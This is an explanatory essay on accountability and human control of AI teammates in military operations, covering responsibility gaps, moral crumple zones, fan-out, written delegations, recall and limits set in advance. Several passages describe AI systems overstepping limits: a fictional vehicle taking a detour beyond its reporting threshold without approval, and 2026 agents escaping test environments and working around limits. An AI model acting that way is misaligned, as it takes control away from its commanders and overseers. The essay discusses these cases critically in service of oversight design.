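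Some writers have considered making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses the idea partly because responsibility for AI agents could become so diffuse that it "loses its bite". Suing a company can help victims because companies have money and people who run them. A military AI system has no money of its own, so the defence ministry would still have to pay.

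A machine can help with the fourth question by recording what it did. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes this traceability from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. A machine also cannot ground a fleet or apologise on behalf of a government.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly to blame because a machine's choice came between. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued for its existence in roughly four steps:

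1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual describes what the machine will do. If it behaves as described, the operator answers for the result, and if it does not, the manufacturer does.
3. A machine that learns while in use changes its own rules, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
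4. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to blame either of them, and there is nobody else to blame.

One of Matthias's examples is a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Armed forces can weaken the third step by freezing a model before testing it, so that it does not learn during a mission. But even a frozen model may encounter a situation that nobody tested.

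Sparrow applied the idea to weapons by imagining an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned buyers of the risk, and they cannot control a system built to make its own choices. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this target, so blaming the commander would be unfair. The machine cannot bear the blame either. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

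Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

Both arguments depend on the claim that the person neither chose the harmful act nor could have foreseen it. Giving AI a teammate role makes it much more plausible that the person did not choose the act. A pilot who follows software's advice still chooses to attack, even if the software described the target wrongly. When an aircraft has its own task, it selects the specific act within limits that people have set.

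The second half depends on how precise foresight must be. A commander who has read that an aircraft misidentifies 2% of vehicles can foresee that it will hit some wrong vehicles, though not which ones or when, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

### Is the commander responsible anyway?

Military officers can be held responsible for acts they did not choose. Filler gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew's negligence causes a collision. The Navy can still remove her, because her job was to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. Filler applies the same reasoning to commanders who delegate attacks to machines, and blames any gap in responsibility on the institutions that allowed it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke also replies to Sparrow that the problem can be solved within the chain of command.

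The captain's case shows that armed forces can always make somebody answerable, but not that this person is morally to blame, because removing a captain is a judgement about her fitness for command. The case therefore helps more with the fourth question than with the first.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes that a person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in exchange for the prestige of a high office. Consent makes this arrangement fairer only if it is real, which is doubtful when a superior can order a junior officer to take the post.

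Criminal liability is harder to establish. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes they culpably failed to prevent or punish, but it was written for human subordinates. If a machine cannot commit a crime, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent. Liability is easier to establish when a commander deliberately uses a machine to kill civilians, because the commander has then committed the crime.

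Command responsibility also depends on what the commander knew. In the *Blaškić* case, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected negligence as a basis for it. According to Malik and colleagues, the judges required that a superior have information putting them on notice of offences, and held that knowing of just any risk, however low, was not enough. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, is broader, covering military commanders who "should have known". But a commander may have no warning before a machine acting at high speed causes harm.

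The state remains responsible in all these cases, but it may not have to answer to domestic oversight bodies for its decisions. Malik and colleagues write that no national legislature has reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. They want governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising offensive systems that could affect civilian infrastructure. Of the six democratic oversight bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notification today. Several have general access to secret material but not to reports on particular operations.

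Another reply is that the gap exists but doesn't matter much. People already live with accidents that are nobody's fault, and Matthias notes that society shares their cost, for example through taxes and insurance. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war too, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. The philosopher John Danaher goes further and argues that gaps can sometimes be welcome, because they spare people the burden of tragic choices (*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the argument). Filler thinks leaders should feel that burden, and fears that AI will become a "moral car wash" that lets them treat killing as something a system authorised.

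A gap in accountability seems tolerable when an AI refuelling planner causes a delay that nobody could have predicted. It is much harder to accept when people are killed, because a leader who does not feel responsible for the deaths has less reason to limit the next attack.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest operator can be blamed for the failure of a system they barely controlled. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

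Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators turned off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, so the operators had to infer its level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored earlier trouble with the filters that set off the accident.

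The crew of Air France Flight 447 faced a similarly misleading system. Once the aircraft's nose was too high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot began to correct the problem, the readings became valid and the warning started again. Airbus had already begun replacing the type of speed sensor that iced over, but not on this aircraft. News reports still focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control".

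Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and news reports blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiry. An inquiry into a military strike may also take months, but the strike is often reported within hours.

A person who approves an AI system's advice is particularly likely to be blamed for its errors, so the crumple zone is as much a risk in augmentation as in teammate roles. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug, where people blame the nurse whose job was to catch the mistake. An officer who approves a target every 20 seconds is in much the same position. At that pace, human approval is worse than useless as a safeguard, because it stops few errors and draws attention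 away from whoever set the pace.

The lending experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* suggest that people do assign blame in this way. Across four studies, about 1,800 participants rated a human team member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI system instead of a person, although nothing showed which member was at fault. They did so even when they imagined being the human, apparently because they thought the AI had less autonomy.

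If that explanation is right, people may blame operators less as machines visibly make more of their own choices. Other research is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more than human ones. Banking and driving are also very different from combat, where the public may want a culprit more urgently.

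### People as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, proposes a model that makes operators responsible and gives them the means to exercise that responsibility. Wood compares autonomous systems with military dogs. A dog's handler cannot see into its mind or be certain what it will do, but knows it well enough to judge when to take off the muzzle. If the dog then bites the wrong person, the handler is responsible. Wood wants people who work with opaque AI systems to think of themselves as handlers rather than users, because users expect a tool to behave predictably.

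The proposal gives people different duties:

- Designers and trainers should give the system a wide range of training conditions and, where possible, make its processes open to checking. They should also let its future handlers take part.
- Handlers should learn what data the system trained on, try to trick or break it, and find out how its trainers corrected its mistakes. In the field, they decide whether using it would be lawful and safe, and they must halt a strike if it would not. Afterwards they help to investigate failures and have a say in retraining.
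- Commanders tell handlers what to achieve with the system, but an order does not relieve handlers of their duty to refuse an unlawful use.

This would be better than giving a pilot a new aircraft and a short briefing. A handler who has spent weeks making the system fail can foresee more of its mistakes, so it is fairer to hold the handler responsible for them. The arrangement would also give the person nearest the machine a recognised right to stop it.

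Wood acknowledges that AI differs from a dog in several ways. A fault in networked software can affect many machines at once, while one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. AI systems fail because of bad data, jamming or programming errors rather than fear or excitement, so handlers would have to look for different signs. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots. One soldier ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot, which defeats the purpose of sending it into danger.

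Other differences between dogs and AI may matter more for accountability. Updates can change an AI system suddenly. Armed forces also buy many models already trained, and a supplier is unlikely to let every future handler watch the training. A dog handler usually has one dog, while a pilot may have to supervise several aircraft while flying another jet. Wood hopes "gut feelings" will give handlers a quick check, but these may be useless against a failure that looks nothing like the ones they saw in training. A handler who cannot know the system or stop it in time is still a crumple zone, taking the blame for harm they could not prevent.

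### Agency spread across people and machines

Some philosophers see people and machines as a network that acts together, and spread responsibility across all of it rather than searching for one responsible person. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists Luciano Floridi, J. W. Sanders and Mark Coeckelbergh among those who favour such approaches, and cites evidence that ordinary people already distribute responsibility this way.

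The network view describes the causes of accidents well. At Three Mile Island, for example, managers, designers, regulators and operators all contributed. The view is less useful for deciding who must act, because nobody has to answer for the share of responsibility assigned to the machine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that human-AI teaming can spread agency in ways that obscure who is responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* proves that accountability in human-AI groups is impossible under certain formal conditions. A commander may be able to avoid those conditions by limiting what the machines do.

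Armed forces can accept that many people and machines caused a harm and still divide responsibility only among the people. Australia's defence policy comes close to this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each function that uses AI, and forbids transferring accountability to a technology. Officers must document each delegation and each transfer of accountability from one officer to another.

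*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) would likewise put the commander at the centre. It argues that meaningful human control assumes people manage machines closely, and that as machines gain autonomy, a person's role becomes more like command, which means setting the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission. Wood's handler knows more about the machine, but a commander has more power over when and where it is used. An accountability system needs to cover both of them, or the handler will answer for decisions made several ranks higher.

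### One strike, two versions

In The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Nicholas Carroll describes an operator who trusts an AI system's high confidence and approves a strike on the wrong building. Carroll asks whether the fault lies with the operator, the developers, the commander or none of them. The answer depends on what each person knew and could have done. Comparing the strike with one that nobody approved also helps. Hellström (2012) made a similar comparison between war scenarios with and without robots in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*.

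Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is hunting missile launchers alongside a crewed fighter. At dusk, it mistakes a lorry carrying a well-drilling rig for a launcher, and its missile kills the three people in the lorry. The developer had trained its software on very few pictures of drilling rigs. Testers had seen it make this mistake in 6 of 40 low-light trials and had recommended checking targets with a second sensor at dusk. An official had approved the aircraft on that condition, but left the condition out of the summary sent to squadrons.

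In the first version, the aircraft recommends an attack and shows the pilot a picture labelled "launcher, 94%". The pilot has 15 seconds, sees a long tube on a lorry and approves. In the second, the commander has given the aircraft standing permission to attack any launcher in the valley until midnight. It fires without the pilot's approval, and the pilot finds out afterwards.

| Person | What they knew | How they could have prevented the first strike | How they could have prevented the second |
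|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data had few drilling rigs | Add pictures, or make the software flag unfamiliar vehicles | The same |
| Tester | The software made 6 errors in 40 low-light trials | Refuse to pass the aircraft for use at dusk | The same, with more reason, because no pilot would check the target |
| Approving official | The test results and the missing condition | Send squadrons the condition | The same, or refuse to allow attacks without a pilot's approval |
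| Commander | Only the summary | Ask about low light and require a second sensor | The same, or end the permission before dusk |
| Pilot | In the first version, the picture and label; in the second, nothing until after the launch | Refuse, or take another look | Nothing |

In both versions, the official is most to blame because they knew about the danger and failed to pass it on. The pilot in the first version made a real choice, but many careful pilots would have made the same one with that picture and 15 seconds to decide. In the second version, the commander bears more of the blame because the standing permission replaced the pilot's decision. A commander should ask how well an aircraft's sensors work in the dark before letting it attack on its own until midnight.

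A war crimes conviction is unlikely in either version, because everyone involved honestly believed the aircraft was attacking launchers. Some of them might still be disciplined under their own country's military law. The state is responsible for the aircraft's conduct in both cases. Whether the state broke the law of armed conflict depends largely on whether its forces took feasible precautions, and the missing condition is strong evidence that they did not.

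The two versions differ most in what an inquiry is likely to correct. After the first, investigators might blame the pilot, order more training and stop there, leaving the next squadron with the same faulty summary. After the second, they have no pilot's decision to blame, so they have to ask why the commander gave the permission, which leads them to the summary and the official. The strike with less human involvement could therefore be easier to trace to the people who might have prevented it, if the commander put the permission in writing.

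The kind of handler Wood proposes would have helped in both versions. Someone who had attended the low-light trials would have known about the drilling rigs without needing the summary, and could have kept the aircraft from attacking at dusk.

If thorough tests found no such errors and nobody had reason to expect one, the second version contains a genuine responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks the families are owed knowledge of who was responsible for the deaths and what that person's reasons were. The state can compensate them and correct the software, but it cannot tell them this. In the first version, the pilot could at least explain why the lorry looked like a launcher.

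That gap should close after the first such mistake, if the air force investigates it and tells its commanders. Anyone who then sends the same aircraft out at dusk without a second sensor knows about a specific danger and can no longer claim that the next strike was unforeseeable.

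## What would human control of an AI teammate require?

People can fairly answer for an AI teammate only if they have real control over it. The National Academies committee drew on work for NATO by Boardman and Butcher, who set five conditions for meaningful human control. A person must have:

1. freedom of choice
2. the ability to change what the system does
3. time to step in and make that change
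4. enough understanding of the situation
5. the ability to predict what the system will do and how its surroundings will affect it.

Boardman and McNeish list a sixth requirement, understanding of the system itself, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). In their account, a person can meet each of the six to a different degree, for example by having plenty of time but little understanding. They also warn of "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy.

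### Which conditions does a teammate role strain?

Software that only advises mostly limits a person's freedom of choice, because it determines which options they see. When AI acts as a teammate, it is harder for people to have enough time to make decisions, understand the system and predict what it will do.

Suppose an uncrewed jet escorts a crewed fighter and watches the sky behind it. An intruder may appear while the pilot is busy. If the escort and the intruder fly towards each other at 300 metres per second each, they close a gap of 60 kilometres in 100 seconds, and the pilot may need much of that time just to notice. The pilot also understands less of the situation, because the escort watches that part of the sky so that the pilot doesn't have to, and the pilot's information about it comes mostly from the machine that needs checking. And since the escort chooses how to protect the fighter,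 the pilot cannot be sure whether it will turn towards the intruder, jam its radar or stay close.

Freedom of choice suffers too. The pilot can still order the escort home, but doing so would leave nobody watching the rear.

### What designers must build

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) lists what software needs to work with people as a team. The list predates today's AI, but it covers coordination, which a more capable machine still needs. The table applies the list to the escort.

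| Challenge | What a designer must build | How far 2026 systems provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the joint task, and signal before dropping out | A message that the escort is about to leave its post | Software can report the faults it detects, but not the ones it misses |
| Model what others intend | An estimate of whether the pilot is attacking, withdrawing or in trouble | Weakly; researchers have no agreed measure of a machine's understanding |
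| Be predictable | Behaviour steady enough for pilots to learn | Better in narrow flight software than in general-purpose agents |
| Take direction | Orders and limits that the pilot can change in flight | Partly; F-22 pilots have redirected uncrewed jets in tests |
| Show status and intentions | A display of the current task, the next move and the reason | Language models explain fluently, but not always accurately |
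| Read other people's signals | Software that responds to a pilot's turn, pause or silence | Good with words; unclear for a pilot's behaviour in flight |
| Negotiate goals | A way to object and offer an alternative | Language models can do this in conversation; the jets mainly carry out orders |
| Plan together | A plan that people and machines can revise as they go | Experimental planning tools draft options that people can edit |
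| Manage attention | Alerts that put urgent news first and hold back the rest | Alerts are easy to build; judging what a busy pilot needs is still hard |
| Keep coordination cheap | Few, short messages | Unclear, because accounts of flight tests include little about pilots' workload |

An aircraft's autopilot shows why managing attention is hard. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limit, and then have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to fly. The usual remedy is an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

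Making a machine more adaptable can make it less predictable. If an AI escort adjusted to each pilot's habits, pilots would find it harder to learn what it will do. One proposed remedy for poor behaviour is a set of limits that people can change while the machine is working, without rewriting its code.

*Coactive Design*, by Johnson et al., reduces most of the list to three qualities. Observability means others can see a machine's status and what it knows about the task, the team and its surroundings. Predictability means others can rely on its actions when planning their own. Directability means they can influence what it does, by giving it orders or just warning it. All three work in both directions, so the escort should also be able to observe, predict and warn the pilot.

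Johnson et al. describe a field study in which a science team worked remotely with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch it carry out their commands, so they struggled to tell what had gone wrong and could not see why it had made certain decisions. Another robot they describe asked people for help with questions such as "Are these rocks?" and decided for itself if nobody answered in time. Letting the machine decide is sensible when a slow vehicle is avoiding rocks, but it would be dangerous if an aircraft were asking whether a target is military.

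More information does not always give people more control. Johnson et al. want designers to provide only as much of each quality as the work requires. Chiou and Lee similarly warn in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that too many options or too much information can overwhelm people. A pilot who has to read a paragraph every time the escort turns may miss an important turn.

NASA's three tenets for teams of people and autonomous systems overlap with these qualities:

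- Two-way communication about goals and reasons requires a channel through which the pilot can explain the purpose of a patrol and the escort can object. Language models make the conversation possible, but a sensible reply doesn't prove that the aircraft will act on the purpose.
- Transparency means showing what the machine is doing, which is easy, and why, which is much harder when a learned model made the choice.
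- An operator-directed interface lets a person reassign tasks as conditions change. The escort's pilot might take back the radar watch but leave the escort to fly itself. Today's aircraft offer only a simple version of this.

In *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*, NASA researchers Lachter, Brandt and Shively (2017) list the failures they had in mind: automation that breaks down in unusual conditions, displays that hide how it works, trust that does not match its reliability, and operators who lose track of the situation. In an initial NASA model, described in *Human Automation Teaming*, the human carried out actions, which would make the machine an adviser. Letting the operator decide who does what allows the machine to be a teammate. By 2021, Shively had added shared awareness of the situation and meaningful human control to the three tenets, as described in *Human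 Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

A well-designed machine still needs some of a person's attention. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, found a way to measure how many robots one person can operate. A common formula is:

FO = NT/IT + 1

FO is fan-out. NT, or neglect time, is how long a machine performs acceptably when left alone. IT, or interaction time, is how long a person needs to restore its performance. If a machine can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15, then:

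FO = 60/15 + 1 = 5

While the first machine works alone for 60 seconds, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each of four others. But machines also have to wait. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, distinguish delays while the operator works out a problem, deals with other aircraft, or fails to notice that something has changed. If these delays add 15 seconds to each intervention:

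FO = 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

In the simulations in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), including waiting times cut the predicted number of aircraft an operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The number fell by 36% even when the system was highly automated and operators stepped in only for exceptions. Asking people to handle only the exceptions therefore does not remove the problem, because they first have to notice and understand each one.

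The formula also assumes that the operator does nothing else. In the example with five machines, each takes a fifth of the operator's time. A fighter pilot who can spare only a quarter of their attention could manage one machine.

Better AI should lengthen neglect time, but the benefit may be smaller than it seems if operators need time to catch up on what each machine has been doing. If each machine can work alone for ten minutes and then needs only 15 seconds of the operator's attention, the formula gives 41 machines. Adding a minute of catching up per machine reduces that to 9.

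Machines on the same mission also tend to need help at the same time. If jamming affects five escorts at once and the pilot spends 15 seconds on each, the last flies for a minute without help, covering 15 kilometres at 250 metres per second.

Crandall (2009) considers neglect time and interaction time useful but not sufficient. They are also limited as measures of control because they depend on how well a machine performs. An escort could protect its fighter very well for ten minutes while flying through airspace that its commander wanted it to avoid. A person may therefore be able to operate more machines than they can control.

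### A written order for one escort

Good engineering gives people the means of control, but the air force still has to decide who will use it and what the machine may do. Suppose one uncrewed jet is to escort a fighter on a two-hour patrol along a coast. Its commander could start with a written delegation, here with invented details:

- Task: watch the sky behind the fighter, and move between it and any aircraft that approaches.
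- Area: stay within 40 kilometres of the fighter, and never fly over land.
- Time: from 14:00 to 16:00, when the authority ends unless the commander renews it.
- Forbidden acts: firing at a target that the pilot has not approved, flying within 10 kilometres of an airliner, or passing the task to another machine.
- Reports: tell the pilot before leaving the rear sector, when a sensor fails, and when only 30 minutes of spare fuel remain.

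Boardman and McNeish count limits on time, area and behaviour as forms of control, along with conditions for aborting a mission. A ban on the machine delegating its task is necessary because Hepworth and colleagues envisage a machine dividing its mission into parts and assigning them to other machines. Without the ban, part of the job could go to an aircraft the commander had never considered.

The order also has to settle conflicts between its instructions. For example, if an intruder approaches from over land, the escort cannot protect the fighter in the usual way without breaking a limit. The commander should decide beforehand that the limit comes first, or choose another limit.

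One named commander should sign the order and answer for it. The pilot directs the escort from minute to minute but has no time during combat to draft its limits, so a squadron commander might set them. If the pilot hands control of the escort to the crew of a radar aircraft, the crew should acknowledge the handover before the pilot gives it up. Otherwise each may think the other is in charge.

### Tests and records

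The air force should test the pilot, fighter, escort and radio link together. Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each system separately but lose control when the systems interact. For example, two escorts could turn towards the same intruder and leave the rest of the sky unwatched.

The Dstl paper also turns the dimensions of control into sample requirements for designers. One is that a system must allow "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do and act. Each project fills in the bracketed part. For the escort, the requirement might be that pilots notice and correct at least 95 of 100 planted faults within 20 seconds. Testers can check this, and a squadron can see when the aircraft fails it.

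Rare failures take many trials to find. If the escort completes 300 realistic trials without breaking a limit, the air force can be 95% confident that it breaks one in fewer than 1% of such trials. But this result applies only to the software version tested. Boardman and McNeish call for rapid retesting whenever a system is refined, retrained or adapted. The air force could repeat most of the trials in simulation overnight, then fly a smaller number. Until the new version passes, the escort should keep using the old version or return to a simpler task.

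Investigators need records that let them reconstruct a flight. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) proposes a continuous archive of what the system did, the sequence of its decisions and what operators told it. For the escort, the archive should also include the software version, the limits in force, what the pilot's display showed and which messages never arrived. A language model's explanation afterwards cannot replace these records. The escort should also send shortened copies of them during the flight, in case it crashes into the sea.

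Records are of little use unless someone reads them. Boardman and McNeish want a debrief that covers how people used the system as well as how it performed, especially when the system is new or retrained. They also want staff to have a way to report misuse or a loss of control. A pilot who often steers the escort by waypoint because its patrols seem erratic should be able to report the problem before it causes an accident.

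### Lost contact

Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional story to explore lost contact. A commander orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital, to put staying hidden ahead of speed, and to report if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message doesn't get through at first, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches surgery.

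The commander had asked to hear about such a detour, but the vehicle decided alone. Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and most people would probably want the vehicle to keep going. But if a machine may exceed a limit whenever it cannot reach anyone, the limit is weakest when people have the least control. The commander could have avoided this problem with a rule such as "if you cannot reach me, you may add up to 10%, but do not cross the river".

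For the escort, the rule might be to stop any attack that has not reached the point of firing, stay with the fighter for five minutes using its own sensors, then fly home by a set route. But an enemy who learns the rule could send all the escorts home by jamming them. The commander could vary the route and the waiting time, or let unarmed escorts stay longer. The pilot must still know which rule applies, or the fighter may turn into the escort's path.

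### Recall, demotion and wider authority

The pilot and the commander both need the power to recall the escort or reduce its role. The pilot could do this in steps instead of just switching it off. The escort would go from choosing its own position to following the fighter at a fixed distance, and then to flying home. Before it flies home, somebody has to take over watching behind the fighter.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model a system whose authority adjusts during a mission. Using the values from their example, the rate of change is:

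change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

In Maathuis and Cools's simulation of planning a strike, trust started at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, so the result was +0.18 and the machine gained authority. People and AI worked well together for about 30 minutes. Trust then collapsed, the machine abruptly lost its authority, and the expected military advantage fell sharply. This is a weak argument for reducing a machine's authority in steps, because they chose the numbers for a hypothetical operation. Their model also makes military advantage depend partly on the machine's authority, so some of the fall was bound to happen.

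The formula also shows a danger in adding up reasons for and against authority. If uncertainty rose to 1 while trust and awareness stayed the same, the result would still be slightly positive (+0.02), so the escort would keep gaining authority. A commander could prevent this with a separate rule that reduces the escort's authority whenever uncertainty passes a set level, however much the pilot trusts the escort.

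Authority should grow in stages, as it does at Army Cyber Command, whose board can let an agent do one task at a time unsupervised. The escort might progress like this:

1. It flies to points that the pilot chooses.
2. It watches the rear sector and chooses its own position there.
3. It may leave the sector to investigate an aircraft, after telling the pilot.
4. It may jam a radar that is tracking the fighter without asking first.

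Before the trials begin, the air force should decide what evidence each stage requires, so that nobody lowers the standard to suit the results. The squadron whose workload would fall should not make the decision. Success over the sea in daylight would justify giving the AI more authority in those conditions, but not at night over a city. Permission to attack any aircraft of a certain type would be a much larger step, and would also trigger the Pentagon's separate review of autonomous weapons.

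### Three recent models of control

Recent proposals agree that people should set a machine's limits, but differ over how closely they should supervise it afterwards.

Hepworth and colleagues would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command", partly because close control slows machines down and requires constant radio links that an enemy can jam. Their alternative is based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. In a 2020 assessment, Robert Bunker found that several principles of mission command, including understanding the commander's intent and showing disciplined initiative, apply only partly to machines. Hepworth and colleagues think machines can meet these principles in a limited, practical sense. The exception is mutual trust, because a machine cannot trust its commander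 even if the commander has confidence in it.

They base this reassessment largely on their story about the wounded soldier, which illustrates how such a system might work but is not evidence that a real one would. They also acknowledge that researchers have mostly measured how well people understand machines, and have not even defined what it means for a machine to understand people. This gap is serious because the model relies on a machine interpreting its commander's intent.

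The Dstl model differs less from this approach than it seems to, because Boardman and McNeish also count limits set in advance as control. They spread control across a system's life, from policy and design to training, use and debriefing, and expect the right mixture to vary with the context. But they concede that people will find it hard to reassess control quickly during an operation. NATO's research organisation reached a similar view in a report that GovConExec covered in January 2026. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the report identifies 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to training, and concludes that no single solution will work everywhere.

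Annett and Giordano, at the US National Defense University, have developed a model called SYNTHComm ("synthesized command"). Their 2025 version has three layers of people: designers build the system's basic logic, commanders set the mission and its ethical limits, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact and can halt the system. Systems that gather intelligence may have more freedom, but a person must immediately evaluate and approve any choice of target or attack.

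In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) suggests that people could move between being in the loop, on the loop and "near the loop", where they influence the machine's aims and thresholds, as the pace and risk change. In April 2026, Annett and Giordano added five levels of autonomy. When a machine carries out limited tasks under supervision, they want fixed points at which a person must review its work. At the highest level, they rely on testing before deployment and limits in doctrine, because people are no longer involved at the moment of action.

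The models would probably treat the escort differently if it lost contact just as an unidentified aircraft approached:

| Model | Main source of control | What the escort could do | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human command | The commander's intent, limits and instructions on when to report | Use its initiative to protect the fighter | That a machine can interpret intent under pressure |
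| Dstl's context-appropriate involvement | Design, testing, training and limits suited to the mission | Whatever its tested limits allow | How much time and understanding is "sufficient" |
| SYNTHComm (2025) | Designers, commanders and supervisors, with human approval for attacks | Manoeuvre, but not fire | How supervisors can keep in contact despite jamming |

The most workable plan for the escort would combine mission command's clear purpose, Dstl's measurable requirements, and SYNTHComm's rule that a person approves attacks. None of these three approaches comes with published evidence that it keeps people in control of a real team.

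### Can people oversee a machine that acts faster than they do?

Many decisions, particularly in cyber and missile defence, happen too fast for a person to check. Waiting for approval may make a machine useless, but if it acts without approval, the person watching can only find out what it has already done. On this view, people cannot oversee decisions made at machine speed, and claiming that they can falsely reassures the public.

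Annett and Giordano reply that some delay is worth having because it gives people time to judge how much an attack would harm civilians and whether it would be lawful. This works for many attacks on buildings, but not for defending against an incoming missile.

For fast tasks, a better answer is for people to exercise control beforehand. Boardman and McNeish accept that this may be the only option when communications fail, a system has to react too quickly, one person has too many machines to watch, or the information is too complex to follow. Schraagen (2024) likewise argues that meaningful human control over military systems is possible because their autonomy has limits.

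For example, a commander could let a cyber defence agent immediately disconnect any infected office computer. The commander might limit it to 20 computers an hour, forbid it to touch the hospital's network, and require it to reconnect each computer after 30 minutes unless a person decides otherwise. Nobody approves each action, but the commander has set a limit on how much harm a mistake can do.

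This reply depends on limits that the machine can reliably follow. A clock can enforce a time limit, and a separate flight computer can keep the escort inside its area as long as its position data is accurate. But a limit such as "attack only hostile aircraft" relies on the same recognition software that might misidentify an aircraft. Some judgements, such as whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm, are even harder to express as limits.

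Limits set beforehand also go out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour of an event that would make the commander change the order, such as a ferry full of refugees entering the area. After two hours without contact, the chance that the order is out of date is about 10%. After two days, it is over 90%. The commander therefore has much more control over an escort whose authority expires after two hours than over a drone that waits over the sea for a week under the same order.

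An AI agent that can write code and use many tools may find a way around its limits, as agents did in 2026 when they escaped test environments. Those limits must therefore be enforced outside the agent, by software and permissions it cannot change. Even if two sides' machines stay within their limits, they may react to each other in ways that escalate the fighting beyond what either commander intended.

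If nobody can supervise a task as it happens or write reliable limits for it in advance, a commander who wants to keep control should not give it to a machine. In a corridor full of airliners, the escort could still watch the sky and warn the pilot, but it should not have permission to choose targets.
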